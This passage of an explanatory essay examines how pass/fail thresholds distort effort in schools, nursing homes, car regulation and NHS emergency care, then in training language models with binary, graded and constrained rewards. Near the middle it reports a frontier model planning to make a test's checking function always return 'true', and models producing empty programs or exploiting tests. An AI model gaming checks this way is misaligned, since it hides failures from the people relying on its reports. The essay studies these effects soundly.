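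Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied test scores in Chicago's public schools after a school district reform in 1996 and after the federal law, which was similar, took effect there in 2002. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The standard varied in difficulty by grade and year, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils close to whichever standard applied.

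This is good evidence that a pass mark has little effect on cases too far below it to reach it. In the model, agents with less than 6.63 units decide that the prize isn't worth the effort, and the Chicago schools apparently made a similar decision about their pupils.

The result is weaker evidence that the pass mark did harm, because the weakest pupils' scores failed to rise rather than fell. Teachers may have taken time away from these pupils, or worked harder and spent the extra time on others. In the second case, the weakest pupils fell behind their classmates but did not learn less than before. Reading and maths were also the subjects that counted, so these scores can't show whether teachers neglected curiosity or creative thinking, as opponents of test-based pay had feared.

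A school system could instead reward improvement equally for every pupil, whatever their starting level. Teachers would then have a reason to help the weakest pupils with reading and maths. But if Holmstrom and Milgrom are right about substitutes, teachers would also have a reason to neglect everything outside the test for all their pupils, including those who had been safely above the standard.

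### Nursing homes without a pass mark

The American government began publishing report cards on nursing homes in 2002, under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative. The cards covered some aspects of care, such as the percentage of residents with pressure sores, and left out others. Because they gave percentages instead of a pass or fail, a home gained a little from each improvement, and there was no notch at which the gain jumped.

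In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes' scores improved on the aspects of care in the report cards and got worse on the others. Families' choices also became sensitive to the published measures, which gave homes a commercial reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes had reduced the inputs that go into good care, so cost-cutting is an unlikely explanation for the decline. A more natural explanation is that staff moved their effort from one kind of care to another, as they would if m and u shared a fixed resource.

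Lu found in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* that nonprofit homes responded as much as commercial ones, even though they exist to look after residents and not to make a profit. They improved what the cards disclosed and let the less visible aspects slip. Inspectors did cite nonprofit homes for fewer deficiencies, so caring about u may raise its level without preventing it from falling when somebody starts to reward m.

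Researchers disagree about how much effect the report cards had. One team used their earlier introduction in a few pilot states to study them, and found that the report cards were generally unrelated to changes in quality or demand, although homes facing more competition improved more than others. Lu's results are therefore better evidence that this kind of shift can happen than that it is usually large.

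If the shift did happen, it happened without a threshold, so a finer score is no protection against it.

### Cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy rules come closer to the diamond market because they contain real notches in weight. The fuel-economy target falls in steps as cars get heavier. Carmakers have to meet the targets on average across all the cars they sell.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every new vehicle on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year, and sorted them into 10-kilogram weight groups. Each step had more than twice as many vehicles as the weights around it. The excess was confined to the groups right at the steps, so carmakers can evidently control weight very precisely. The smallest class of cars, with engines under 0.66 litres, showed the same pattern.

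In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule, with most of the steps 120 kilograms apart instead of 250. The piles moved to the new steps, as they had with Pakistan's turnover tax. The rules seem to be the only plausible explanation.

Ito and Sallee estimated that the policy had led carmakers to make 10% of the vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. They counted each version of a car once, regardless of how many were sold. The extra weight worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars burn more fuel. It also made the cars more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, whose safety the fuel rules do not take into account. Ito and Sallee put the cost of this added danger at around $1 billion a year. They combined their estimate of the extra weight with other researchers' estimates of how weight affects deaths and a standard money value for a life.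 They did not count accidents, so the figure depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

More effort would not have prevented this harm. A teacher who works longer hours can teach both basic and higher-order skills, and a nursing home can hire more staff. But a car that weighs 110 kilograms more hits a pedestrian with more force, no matter how much work went into designing it. When physics makes the scored and unscored qualities compete, the carmaker can protect the unscored quality only by leaving the weight unchanged.

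Removing the steps would not remove the incentive either. In 2012 the United States adopted a standard that falls smoothly as a car's footprint (the rectangle between its tyres) grows. Without steps, cars should not bunch at any particular size. But Ito and Sallee's theory predicts that carmakers will still make their cars too large, because every bit of extra size makes the target slightly easier, as with the linear bonus in the model. An economist who looked only for bunching would miss this distortion, even if its total were as large as Japan's.

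A single target for all cars would give carmakers no reason to add weight, but meeting it would cost much more for large cars than for small ones. To compare the alternatives, Ito and Sallee estimated what it costs carmakers to change weight and fuel economy, using a subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009 for individual models that beat a fuel target for their weight. Carmakers could qualify a model that fell short by cutting its fuel use or by adding enough weight to get an easier target, so their choices showed which was cheaper.

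In their simulations, if carmakers could not trade, the weight-based rule was more efficient than a single target because it spread the costs more evenly, though the extra weight cancelled part of the gain. A single target with trading was more efficient still, because companies that could save fuel cheaply could sell their surplus to companies for which it was expensive. So the weight-based notches did harm, but whether Japan should have replaced them depended on the available alternative.

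### Emergency patients and the four-hour target

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, send home or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98% at first and 95% from late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in any week had to pay about $300 for each patient who took longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment it received for an emergency patient. Managers could lose their jobs over bad results.

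The four-hour mark is a true notch for each patient. The 95% requirement is a second threshold, but managers, doctors and regulators said in interviews that hospitals tried every day to get as many patients as possible under four hours, whether or not they were close to 95%.

Doctors complained that the clock had become more important than the patient. A medical student described names turning bright red on a screen after three hours. It would have been reasonable to expect hurried doctors to make more fatal mistakes.

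Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found the opposite. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving spiked sharply just before four hours. They estimated what waits would have been without the target much as Kleven and Waseem had estimated Pakistani incomes, leaving out a window from 180 to 400 minutes. The target shortened visits by an estimated 21 minutes on average for patients in that window, and by an estimated 59 minutes for those it moved from after the four-hour mark to before it.

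Estimating the effect on deaths was harder because patients with longer waits tend to be sicker. Moving some of them to just before four hours would raise the death rate there even if the target harmed nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore compared the actual death rate with the rate they would expect from the new mix of patients. Deaths within 30 days were 14% lower than expected, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points.

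After a year, the reduction in mortality was 3.1%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* gives this as a fall from 9% to 8.7% among the affected patients, or around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The reduction was slightly smaller after a year than after a month, even in percentage points, so some patients who survived the first month because of the target may have died later in the year.

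The target distorted doctors' decisions. The share of affected patients whom they admitted to a ward was 4.6 percentage points higher than expected, an increase of about 12%. Yet Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in time spent in hospital or in the number of procedures, which suggests that many of the extra admissions served mainly to end the timed wait. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests, and the cost of care over 30 days rose by about 5%. The target thus improved survival but worsened the use of hospital beds and money, although it measured neither.

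Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues separated the two by comparing groups of patients. Deaths fell most among patients with the most serious diagnoses, whose waits the target shortened the most but whose admissions it raised no more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much as usual, and the fall in deaths hardly changed. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits were responsible.

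Speed and survival were therefore complements for these patients. Gruber and colleagues suggest that doctors needed a target to provide faster treatment, even though it saves lives, because hospitals earned nothing directly from shorter waits and doctors may not have known, or fully taken into account, how a long wait affects a patient. Hospitals could improve m and u together because they had not been making the best use of their time.

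The mortality estimate depends on two assumptions that could fail. One is that doctors didn't choose unusually healthy patients to hurry through. The hurried patients were about as old as expected and about as likely as expected to have come by ambulance. Their earlier hospital records suggested slightly worse health than expected, which, if anything, would make the estimate of lives saved too low.

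The other assumption is that the target had no effect on patients who would have left within three hours anyway. If doctors had delayed their care to attend to somebody at 3 hours 50 minutes, the estimate would miss the harm. Gruber and colleagues checked whether new arrivals waited longer when other patients were about to reach four hours. Those likely to need between three and four hours did, but those likely to leave sooner did not. This is reassuring, though the study can't measure the effect of the whole policy compared with the years before 2004, when hospitals had different staffing and computer systems and kept no systematic record of waits.

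Later evidence supports the link between waiting and death. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on a study of more than five million English patients. Those who waited more than five hours for admission were more likely to die within 30 days, with one extra death for every 82 patients who waited between six and eight hours. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from how ill the patients were. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) uses findings like these to argue for keeping the target, which the health service planned to abolish.

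They also point to a weakness of using a single mark. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the hospital has missed the target and gains nothing under it by treating them before the eighth hour. Yet the study found the extra deaths in those hours. A penalty that grew with every further hour would still give hospitals a reason to treat these patients sooner, but it would also give doctors more reason to admit patients merely to end the recorded wait. Gruber and colleagues compared the target with having no target, so their results don't show which of the two rules would save more lives.

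## Training an AI model on pass/fail rewards

Training a language model on a pass mark can lower an unmeasured quality without anyone deciding to give it up, whereas doctors under the four-hour target could decide how to respond.

### Learning from a group of answers

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in most of its experiments. The model writes several answers to the same problem, 16 in these experiments, and a computer runs each one against the problem's tests. Under a binary reward, each answer earns 1 or 0. The algorithm calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. It then adjusts the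 model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change. The same happens if all 16 fail, even if each passes nine out of ten tests.

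The model therefore learns little from problems that are much too hard or much too easy for it. The hardest problems have little effect on its training, much as the weakest pupils in Chicago got little attention. If the model solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time, only about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain both a pass and a fail. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix faults in real software projects, with eight attempts at each. Under a binary reward, only 47.9% of the groups on average contained any difference in reward to learn from.

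### When selection lowers an unmeasured quality

A simple model of training shows what happens to a quality that the reward ignores, such as readability. Call this quality q, and let p be the share of the model's answers to a problem that pass. Suppose that training only changes how common each existing answer is. In one small step of size s, it multiplies the frequency of every passing answer by 1 + s(1 − p) and that of every failing answer by 1 − sp. (The terms in brackets come from subtracting the average reward, p, from rewards of 1 and 0.)

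The share of answers that pass then rises by s × p(1 − p), and the share that fail drops by the same amount. Passing answers keep their frequencies relative to one another, and so do failing answers, so the average q within each group doesn't change. The overall average changes only because some of the total has moved from one group to the other:

change in average q = s × p(1 − p) × (average q of passes − average q of fails)

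GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which replaces p(1 − p) with its square root. This affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers pass, and the passing answers have an average readability of 6 and the failing ones 7. The overall average is 6.6. With a step size of 0.5, the number of passes rises to 52 and the average readability drops to 6.48. If training continues until every answer passes, readability falls to 6. Selection alone can't lower it further, because all passing answers get the same reward, regardless of readability. If the passing answers had been the more readable ones, the same training would have improved readability.

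So a binary reward lowers q when passing answers tend to be worse on q than failing answers to the same problem. Pooling answers from different problems could make this comparison misleading, because harder problems may need longer programs and also produce more failures. The reward's effect on q is strongest when the model passes about half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, p(1 − p) is about 1/25 of its value at 50%.

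The rule doesn't hold for a real model because all its answers come from the same parameters, rather than each having its own stored frequency. Making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to problems outside the training set. Li and colleagues calculated how training on individual programs would affect a model's chance of writing a known correct solution to the same problem. They used a pass-rate reward and groups in which no program passed every test. In many groups, training on some programs would raise that chance and training on others would lower it.

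The algorithm learns from only a small sample of possible answers, so if two styles of program pass equally often, one may become more common just because it appeared more often in the sample. The algorithm can also be biased. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research showing that GRPO makes answers artificially longer, especially wrong ones, though nobody had rewarded length.

### The cutter chooses, but training selects

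A cutter whose best plan would give a 0.99-carat stone can foresee the premium at one carat and make a heavier stone instead. But training can only reinforce an answer after the model has produced it. If a model writes 16 programs that each pass nine of ten tests, it is as close to the threshold as that cutter, but it learns nothing from them under a pass/fail reward.

The cutter also has a reason to stop, because buyers pay less for a bad cut. A reward based only on tests does not penalize unreadable code. If the only programs that pass are almost impossible to read, training will reinforce them as strongly as it would reinforce elegant ones. But if readable programs pass just as often, the reward does not favor unreadable ones.

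This contrast is less sharp for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that a frontier model, during training, planned to get around the tests by making the checking function always return "true". That is closer to what a cutter does, since the model worked out how to reach the mark before acting. If such a plan succeeds, selection makes it more common.

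### Guessing and confidence

The best evidence that pass/fail training can damage an unmeasured quality concerns confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why a binary score encourages guessing. A model that answers "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

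One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a level of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, while a correct one earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If the model has exactly a 90% chance of being right, its expected gain and loss from answering are both 0.9 points, so it does equally well by abstaining. If its chance is higher, it should answer. The highest expected score is therefore zero up to 90% and rises steadily above that. In tax terms, the rule has a kink (a change in slope) at 90%, not a notch (a jump).

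Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how much training on such scores changes a model. Some false answers also arise in pre-training, so incentives don't explain all of them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pre-training alone.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did run the experiment. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to be sure. One version earned a binary reward for correct answers. Another also stated its confidence, and its reward was

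1 if correct, otherwise 0 − (stated confidence − 1 if correct, otherwise 0)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model receives an average reward of 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for stating 100%. It still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues then measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that always reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

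| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary reward seems to have improved calibration on the trained task. But if a model is always overconfident, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 93% before training to 100% afterwards, on both the trained task and the other datasets. On the trained task, accuracy rose more than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the higher confidence made calibration worse. The model was also no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

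The simple selection rule can't explain this change. The model didn't state its confidence during binary training; Damani and colleagues asked for it only when testing. The algorithm therefore had no confident or doubtful statements to select between, and the change probably came through the shared parameters.

Training on mathematics gave the same pattern. With a binary reward, calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects. Adding the confidence term to the reward lowered these errors to 0.10 and 0.25. Asking a model trained with the binary reward to analyse its own uncertainty helped only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from the change in reward.

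These results are stronger evidence against an incomplete score than against a threshold. Damani and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adding the missing quality to the score, while still giving a full point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. There may be no sensible way to remove the threshold for a question such as somebody's birthday, since a date is either right or wrong.

### Readability and security

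Kirchner and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), found a similar tension between a model's performance on grade-school mathematics and how easily people could judge its solutions. A correct solution that nobody can follow may be of little use to someone who has to decide whether to trust it. They proposed a training method to ease this tension.

Later work on code has mostly tried to reward readability directly. Prashank Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* used reinforcement learning to train two Gemma models to write code that passed its tests and triggered no warnings from automatic code checkers. Kadam compared each model with its untrained version, giving both four attempts at every task and using a program to select one. Training reduced the larger model's maintainability warnings from 19.2 to 12.9 per thousand lines, but an AI judge rated the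 readability and maintainability of its code almost the same before and after training, at 4.48 and 4.51 out of 5. Training improved the warning count, which was part of the reward, much more than the quality it was meant to measure.

None of Kadam's models trained on tests alone, so this experiment doesn't show how a reward for passing tests affects readability. Researchers have documented that reinforcement learning can make answers longer and lead models to exploit tests, but the review found no study that measured either as an effect on code quality.

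Rewarding readability or security without correctness is worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes experiments by Yao and colleagues in which a model rewarded only for code quality learned to produce empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty program has no security holes or confusing variable names. Because the reward did not measure correctness, the answers with the best scores were completely incorrect. Yao and colleagues avoided this by also rewarding correctness.

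Milder versions of the problem occur in security training. The review cites a finding that earlier methods of training models to write secure code often cut the rate of code that was both secure and correct by 14% to 54%. A security scanner alone would not have detected this loss.

A score can also include a quality without affecting it. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), Sijwali and Saha combined partial credit for working code with a security score. They tested each version of their model on only 20 problems, and every program got a perfect security score, so that score couldn't favour one program over another. The best version passed at least one test on only one of the 20 problems, so the programs may have got perfect security scores partly because they did so little. The pilot also had no version with a pass/fail reward, so it can't show whether partial credit was better.

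*Beyond Passing Tests* compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote code that was easier to maintain and more secure, though not faster. This gives some reason to doubt that training has made code worse overall. However, the models differ in much more than their rewards, and any of them might have written even better code if trained on a different reward.

### Fast programs and slow ones

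Running time is a useful test case because a computer can measure it precisely. Jing, Cui and colleagues (*RLPF*, 2026) trained the same model, Qwen3-32B, with several rewards and tested each version on 306 programming tasks. Each task came with a simple working program as a baseline and a faster one by an expert. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages.

| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and faster than the baseline | Correct but no faster | Share of correct programs that were no faster |
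|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 25 | 9 | 26% |
| Correctness only, binary | 153 | 97 | 56 | 37% |
| Running time only | 116 | 97 | 19 | 16% |
| Correctness and speed combined | 167 | 142 | 25 | 15% |

After training with the binary reward for correctness, the model wrote almost four times as many programs that ran faster than the baseline as it had before, although the reward did not depend on speed. A program's speed is useful only if the program works, so correctness and speed were complements in this respect. The binary reward produced as many fast programs as a reward for running time alone, which gave the model little guidance while most of its programs were failing.

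The share of correct programs that were no faster than the baseline rose from 26% to 37%. This doesn't show that training made the model's programs slower. The untrained model solved only 34 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance, and the additional tasks the trained model solved may have been harder to speed up.

The comparison with the combined reward is more informative. The two versions solved a similar number of tasks, but the one with no reward for speed wrote more than twice as many slow programs. Its programs were faster than the untrained model's, but speed improved less than it did with the combined reward. The combined reward also gave some credit to programs that failed at a late stage, so the reward for speed may not account for the whole difference. But when Jing and colleagues removed that credit, 21% of programs were slow, still well below the 37% with no reward for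 speed.

The combined reward contains thresholds too. Most of it is graded by how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert's program the model closes, but a program also earns a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. These bonuses are notches, and removing either one lowered the share of tasks with a program faster than the baseline, from 46% to 32% without the first and to 31% without the second. Jing and colleagues trained each version only once and warn that these comparisons don't prove that every part of the reward is necessary, but the results show no sign that the notches did harm.

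A badly placed speed threshold could make a model's programs less likely to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a reward that depends on both correctness and a speed threshold. With this reward, a correct but slow program can earn no more than one that fails. Training would then not reward the model for getting a program working before making it fast.

### Binary against pass-rate rewards

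The most direct way to test a threshold's effect is to remove it and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this by comparing binary and pass-rate rewards in four pairs of training runs. Their other training method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

| Model and method | Solved in one attempt: binary | Pass-rate | Solved at least once in 16: binary | Pass-rate |
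|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one attempt, the two rewards gave nearly the same result for three of the four pairs, and the binary reward was better for the fourth. With 16 attempts, the binary reward was about two percentage points better for all four. The pass-rate reward sped up early learning in the first pair, but the advantage didn't last.

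The pass-rate reward gave the model more to learn from, but a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to being right. In one problem, the model had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each one, which produced enormous numbers. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a more promising method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the pass-rate reward favoured the first.

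Li and colleagues used another AI model to sort failed programs for 392 problems into those that needed a small repair and those that took the wrong approach, were inefficient or had been tailored to the tests. For 57% of the problems, the reward discouraged a program that needed a small repair while encouraging at least one from the other group.

The selection rule also applies to graded rewards. The unmeasured quality q rises if answers with higher rewards tend to have a higher q, and falls if they tend to have a lower q. Suppose a model writes these 100 programs for one problem.

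| Programs | Tests passed out of ten | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 7 |

The average readability is 5.6. With a step size of 0.5, a binary reward raises it to 5.64, because the programs that pass are slightly more readable than the rest. A pass-rate reward lowers it to 5.44, because it also reinforces the 40 messy programs that pass eight tests. With other figures, the binary reward would do more damage than the pass-rate reward. A smoother reward is safer only if the answers that earn partial credit are also good in the ways that the reward does not measure.

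In larger software projects, partial credit can go wrong for a different reason. Most tests check features that already work, and only a few check the requested change. Xu and colleagues found that under a plain pass-rate reward, breaking something lowered the model's reward 3.71 times as much, on average, as real progress raised it. More than half of the positive advantages went to changes that left the pass rate unchanged, and performance soon collapsed. A binary reward doesn't have this weakness, since the model gets no reward if it leaves the fault unrepaired.

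Xu and colleagues then designed a better graded reward. It counts tests that always pass or fail together as a single test, and gives more weight to tests that fewer kinds of solution pass. It also credits useful steps that the model later undoes. The model trained with this reward solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified problems in one attempt, compared with 34.6% for the model trained with the binary reward. Models trained with three simpler corrections to the pass-rate reward solved between 34.5% and 35.6%. On a harder benchmark, the scores were 20.2% with the new reward, 16.5% with the binary reward, and between 16.9% and 19.5% with the simpler corrections.

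The binary reward therefore wastes groups in which every attempt fails, and a well-designed graded reward can recover some of that loss. But both teams judged their models by tests and didn't report whether the programs were readable, secure or fast, so their results can't show whether a pass mark harms those qualities more than partial credit does.

Separating the two possible causes would take four versions of the same model. Two would train on tests alone, one with a binary reward and one with a graded reward. The other two would use the same forms of reward but include readability in the score. If the threshold is the cause, the graded versions should write more readable code. If the cause is leaving readability out of the score, the versions that include it should do better with either form of reward. People, or at least a tool not used in training, would have to judge the code, since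 Kadam's models reduced their warnings without impressing the judge. Li and colleagues could start without training anything new, by measuring the readability and running time of programs from their eight existing models.

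## Training under a safety limit

Developers can protect a quality without rewarding it by limiting how much of it can be lost in training. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward for its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The aim of training is to find the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most a limit, d.

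A cutter who has settled on a one-carat stone faces much the same problem. The stone must weigh at least 1.00 carat, and within that limit the cutter wants the best cut the crystal allows. If keeping more weight would make the cut worse, the cutter keeps only 1.00 carat. Likewise, if more safety would lower the reward, the best policy is no safer than the limit requires.

### The price of the allowance

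The usual method turns the limit into a price. With R for average reward and C for average cost, the Lagrangian is

L = R − λ × (C − d)

where λ (lambda), called the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost and can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to make L as large as possible and λ to make it as small as possible. If C is above d, raising λ lowers L, so the price rises until the policy becomes safer. If C is below d, lowering λ lowers L, so the price falls, eventually to zero. At a solution neither adjustment has any further effect, which requires

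λ × (d − C) = 0

Mathematicians call this condition complementary slackness. Either the policy uses its whole allowance, or the price is zero and the limit makes no difference.

A policy that leaves some of its allowance unused can't be the best if a riskier policy earns more. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 20 under a limit of 25, and a riskier policy earns more at an average cost of 45. An agent that followed the riskier policy in one attempt out of five, and the first policy in the rest, would have an average cost of exactly 25 and a higher average reward.

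In an invented example, the highest reward available at an average cost of C is 10C − 0.1C². This reward rises with cost until C reaches 50, then falls.

| Limit (d) | Cost of the best policy | Reward | Multiplier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 127.5 | 7 |
| 25 | 25 | 187.5 | 5 |
| 35 | 35 | 227.5 | 3 |
| 60 | 50 | 250 | 0 |

The multiplier is roughly how much the reward would increase if the limit were raised by one unit. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 raises the reward by 4.9.

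A fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost, with no limit, would also lead to a cost of 25. The two rules give different results when the task changes. If unsafe shortcuts become twice as rewarding, the cost rises to 37.5 under the penalty and stays at 25 under the limit. If they become 40% less rewarding, the cost falls to about 8 under the penalty, but the best policy under the limit still uses all 25.

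### How close trained agents come to the limit

Much of the work on trained agents builds on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per attempt of 1,000 steps. Across 18 tasks, they compared PPO, a common training algorithm, with a Lagrangian version of it. The Lagrangian version exceeded the limit by 2.6% as much as ordinary PPO did, but got only 24% as much reward. The limit therefore clearly had an effect, since agents gave up reward to be safer. But the 2.6% counts only unsafe steps above the limit, so it can't show how many of the 25 permitted steps the safer agents used.

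*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs themselves. It compares methods on six game-like tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 5 or 50. Ordinary PPO incurred 2 to 18 times the permitted cost. PPOPID, which sets the penalty from the current excess, its history and its trend, finished within 5% of the limit in 16 of the 18 settings. The table shows the average costs at the middle level of difficulty, including those of SDLA, the paper's new method.

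| Task | Limit | Ordinary PPO | PPOPID | SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 99.6 | 50.3 | 19.0 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 186.4 | 50.4 | 28.0 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 61.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 608.1 | 50.8 | 41.0 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

PPOPID's 18 costs bunch at the limit, but half are slightly above it. A cutter who missed one carat by that much would lose the premium, whereas a small excess during training only raises the penalty on cost. The penalty also reacts late. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this delay makes training alternate between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

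SDLA can start penalizing cost before the average reaches the limit. In 17 of the 18 settings, it earned more reward than PPOPID at a lower cost. The PPOPID agents had therefore used the cost the limit allowed without finding the best policy. One likely reason is that the ordinary penalty falls whenever cost is below the limit, so training puts little pressure on agents to find safer ways to earn the same reward. The PPOPID figures come from archived runs, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

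A limit doesn't always bind. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary PPO stayed within the limit in two tasks without any penalty, as in the last row of the worked example. They also trained a Lagrangian version of PPO with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it, as in the example.

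Training can also end with costs well below the limit. In two *CRAX* tasks, the Lagrangian version of another algorithm, SAC, ended with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 under a limit of 25. It earned less reward than the Lagrangian version of PPO, which used most of the allowance. Tomilin and colleagues describe some other cautious policies as underusing their safety budget. If researchers regard unused allowance as a fault, they will tend to choose methods that use more of it.

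The results from Yu and colleagues also make it hard to say whether a fixed penalty would be better. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, a method that subtracts cost from reward had a cost of 0.69 and a reward of 237.7, while PPOPID had a cost of 43.9 and a reward of 231.5. But on the middle level of Remedy Rush, the penalty method earned a reward of 0.01, compared with PPOPID's 32.9, and on the hardest level of Detonator's Dilemma the penalty method's cost was almost four times the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies a cost limit to training robot models, objects to fixed penalties because the result depends so much on a hand-chosen weight.

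Another option is to set the safety limit to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) did this for all the existing methods it tested, aiming for policies that are almost certain to be safe. The best policy then has no allowance to use up, but it may earn much less reward.

### Limits on harmful answers

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. They used people's judgments to train one model to score how helpful answers are and another to score how harmful they are. The harmfulness score is called the cost, and zero marks the border between harmless and harmful.

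Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Because training can't easily guarantee that for every answer, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Three answers with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one harmful answer with a cost of 3.

"Safe RLHF" started with a small model, Alpaca-7B, and trained it in three rounds, adding prompts from the second round on that were designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers also became more helpful. By the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly held its harmlessness steady and improved its helpfulness, as expected when the weight on the harm penalty falls. The limit did not apply to the share of harmful answers, so the 2.45% doesn't show how close the model came to the limit.

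Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to meet its limit. Requiring high confidence that it will should push the average cost somewhat below the limit.

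### Capping a score before it misleads

Developers can also put a threshold on the score they train the model to raise. This makes sense when the score is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how a model can keep gaining points from a learned reward while people's actual preference for its answers levels off or falls.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human's reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other measures of wording and variety to stand in for true quality. As training raised either score, this average first improved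 and then got worse. They call the turning point a "proxy point".

They then set thresholds at the turning points and trained the model to reach them while changing as little as possible from its original version. One variant required each score to be at or above its threshold, and another required it to equal the threshold. Both produced better replies than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the scores. The exact variant also held up better when training ran three times as long.

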